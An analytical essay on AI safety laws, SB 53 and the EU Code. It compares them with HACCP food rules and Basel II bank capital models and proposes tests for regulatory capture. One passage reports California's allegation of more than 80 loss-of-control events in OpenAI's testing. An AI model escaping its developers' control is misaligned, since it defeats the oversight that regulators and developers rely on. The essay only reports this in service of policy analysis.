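SB 53 is weak evidence for the theory that safety rules protect leading AI companies from competition. Tran (2025) records in *Governing Frontier AI* that OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against the bill and that Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had opposed SB 1047 but praised SB 53 as more balanced. SB 53 also calls for plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give start-ups and universities some of the capacity that only rich companies now have.

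A company may oppose a law that would still hurt its rivals more, so corporate opposition doesn't settle whether the law would entrench leading companies. The forum post *reverse regulatory capture* recommends equal scepticism towards companies that lobby for regulation and those that lobby against it, since either may be self-interested. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* notes that even some challengers to the leading companies have asked governments to act. Entrenchment is a more serious worry in Europe, where the lower compute threshold may soon cover many smaller developers and no revenue test protects them.

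### Food safety: Pillsbury and NASA

Lawmakers have borrowed safety methods from industry before, with very different results. In 1959 Pillsbury, an American flour company, began to develop food for NASA's astronauts. Food poisoning in a spacecraft could have been fatal, but testing the finished food was an inefficient way to prevent it, because each test destroyed a pack. If 1 pack in 1,000 is contaminated, testing 60 packs has a 6% chance of finding any contamination, and a 95% chance requires testing about 3,000.

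Pillsbury, working with NASA and the US Army's laboratories at Natick, turned to controlling the production process. Staff listed what could go wrong at each step and picked the steps where they could prevent it. They set a measurable limit for each of those steps, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and recorded whether production stayed within it. This became Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP.

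Pillsbury presented the method publicly in 1971 and trained federal inspectors in it. The Food and Drug Administration soon used parts of it in rules for canned food, but most of the industry did not have to adopt it for decades. During that time, scientists outside Pillsbury revised it, and a federal advisory committee settled its principles. In 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box sickened more than 700 people and killed four children. The Department of Agriculture required HACCP plans in meat and poultry plants in 1996, and Congress extended hazard analysis to most other food facilities in 2011.

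A meat plant still writes its own plan, much as a developer writes its own framework under SB 53. But the government did not rely on the plan alone. In 1994 it banned the sale of raw ground beef containing the dangerous bacterium *E. coli* O157. The 1996 rule added limits on how often *Salmonella* could appear in samples, and government inspectors already worked in the plants.

By 2010, recorded infections with *E. coli* O157 were 44% lower than in the late 1990s, while *Salmonella* infections had hardly changed. The fall in *E. coli* infections can't be attributed to HACCP alone, because several reforms happened together. A federal appeals court had also weakened the *Salmonella* limits in 2001 by ruling that the department couldn't close a plant merely for failing them.

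### Banking: the Basel II accord

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, so that losses don't immediately fall on depositors. The Basel Committee, on which central banks and bank supervisors sit, sets the international minimum. Its 1988 accord used fixed weights. An ordinary mortgage counted at half its value, and a bank needed capital equal to 8% of the weighted total:

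£100 million × 50% × 8% = £4 million

Large banks argued that these weights were crude and that their own models measured risk better, which was partly true. The Basel II accord of 2004 therefore let banks use their models if supervisors approved them. The committee supplied the formula, and the bank estimated inputs such as the chance that a borrower would default.

In June 2007 the British mortgage lender Northern Rock got approval to use its own risk model under Basel II. Its risk weight for mortgages fell from 50% to about 15%, so £100 million of mortgages now needed only £1.2 million of capital. It announced a higher dividend in July. In September depositors queued outside its branches to withdraw their money. Northern Rock failed because it could no longer borrow in the markets, not because its model had misjudged its customers. American banks also weren't yet using Basel II when the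 financial crisis began, so it would be wrong to blame the accord for the whole crisis.

Later evidence about the models themselves is more damaging. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German loans and found that the banks' official estimates systematically understated how often borrowers defaulted, by half a percentage point to a full point. The banks charged these borrowers higher interest, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they had told the supervisor.

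In 2013 the Basel Committee compared how 32 banks assessed similar borrowers. The assessments differed enough to move a typical capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points. In 2017 the committee agreed on a general floor. A bank using its own models may now reduce its total risk-weighted assets to no less than 72.5% of the figure under the standard method, though countries are still phasing this in. The committee took 13 years, from 2004 to 2017, to agree on this correction, even though banking regulators had far more staff and experience than AI regulators do.

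### Which precedent AI resembles

| | Meat plants | Banks under Basel II | Developers under SB 53 | Developers under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Federal inspectors in the plant | Supervisors approve the models and examine the bank | No routine inspection | AI Office receives full documents |
| Outcome data | Frequent illnesses that health officials can trace | Frequent defaults, but rare crises | Reports mostly after injury or death | Reports of serious incidents, including cyber breaches |
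| Independent standards | Legal limits on some bacteria | Common formula and minimum ratio | None for an acceptable level of risk | Duty to reduce risk, but no fixed limit |

AI regulation resembles banking regulation more than food safety regulation. In both AI and banking, the company estimates its own risk and has to do more if the estimate is high. A food inspector can check a cooking temperature with a thermometer, but deciding whether a model "significantly helps" an attacker takes judgement. The comparison with banking fits the EU law better than the California one, because the AI Office has some of a bank supervisor's powers and California has almost none.

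Checking risk estimates against outcomes is even harder for AI than for banks. Researchers could show that German banks were wrong because thousands of borrowers had repaid or defaulted. Suppose an AI developer estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without an attack is 99% under the developer's estimate and 90% under the true figure, so a regulator could learn very little from a decade without attacks about which figure was correct.

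Loss of control may become an exception. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 such events during testing, which is enough to start looking for patterns. If developers had to report every event, even when no one was hurt, regulators could track them somewhat as health officials track food poisoning.

### Three tests for capture

These precedents suggest asking whether a law's gaps consistently favour the companies, whether the regulator can change the borrowed content, and whether outsiders can verify compliance.

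Nearly every gap in a law favours the companies it regulates, so that alone doesn't show that a gap was inherited. It is stronger evidence if the companies' own documents have the same gap, or if the companies requested it. Two of SB 53's gaps meet this test. The law doesn't require measurable thresholds, and its definition of catastrophe leaves out discrimination. Other gaps don't meet it, because company frameworks covered cyberattacks under human supervision and some promised outside audits, while the law covers neither. California also counts much smaller disasters as catastrophic than the companies did.

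The Code departs from company practice more often, usually to the companies' disadvantage. It requires developers to assess manipulation, look for unknown risks and define measurable tiers. The main exception is discrimination risk, which the next draft made optional after Google and Microsoft asked for the change. Wei and colleagues found that experts worry about both weak regulation and regulation that over-emphasises certain goals. The Code is more open to the second criticism than the first, and SB 53 is open to both.

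California's regulators can't change the content of a framework, so a stricter threshold would require a new statute. In Europe, the company also writes its own risk tiers, but the AI Office can reject its reasons for accepting a risk, and the Commission can demand safeguards. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so nobody knows how willing it will be to overrule a developer.

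Verification is weak under both laws, for opposite reasons. Anyone can read a Californian framework or transparency report, but nobody routinely checks it against the company's records. The AI Office receives unredacted documents and samples from tests, but it must keep much of this confidential. Outside evaluators could help under both, though Yew and Judge point to a parallel with credit-rating agencies. Banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which gave the agencies a reason to award good ratings.

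| Test | SB 53 | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Do the gaps consistently favour the companies? | Often, but some don't come from company practice | Mostly no; discrimination is the main exception |
| Can the regulator change the content? | No, only the legislature can | Partly, through the AI Act |
| Can outsiders verify compliance? | The public can read the documents, but routine checks are lacking | The AI Office can check; the public mostly can't |

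SB 53 does poorly on the regulator's power and has mixed results on the gaps. The Code does better on both but is also weak on public verification. A poor result doesn't prove cognitive capture, since legislators may knowingly accept a weak law to get any law passed. That plausibly explains the missing audits in California. It explains the unmeasurable thresholds less well, because Stelling and colleagues found low scores throughout the companies' frameworks, so a legislature that looked to those frameworks for good practice would have seen few stricter examples.

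A floor like Basel's is one possible remedy that would keep the benefits of borrowing. For a few dangers, a regulator could set the threshold at which certain safeguards become compulsory, such as a specified level of help that a model can give with a biological weapon. Developers could choose a stricter threshold but not a looser one. They would still design most of the tests and safeguards, where their knowledge is most useful, while the state would decide how much danger is too much.
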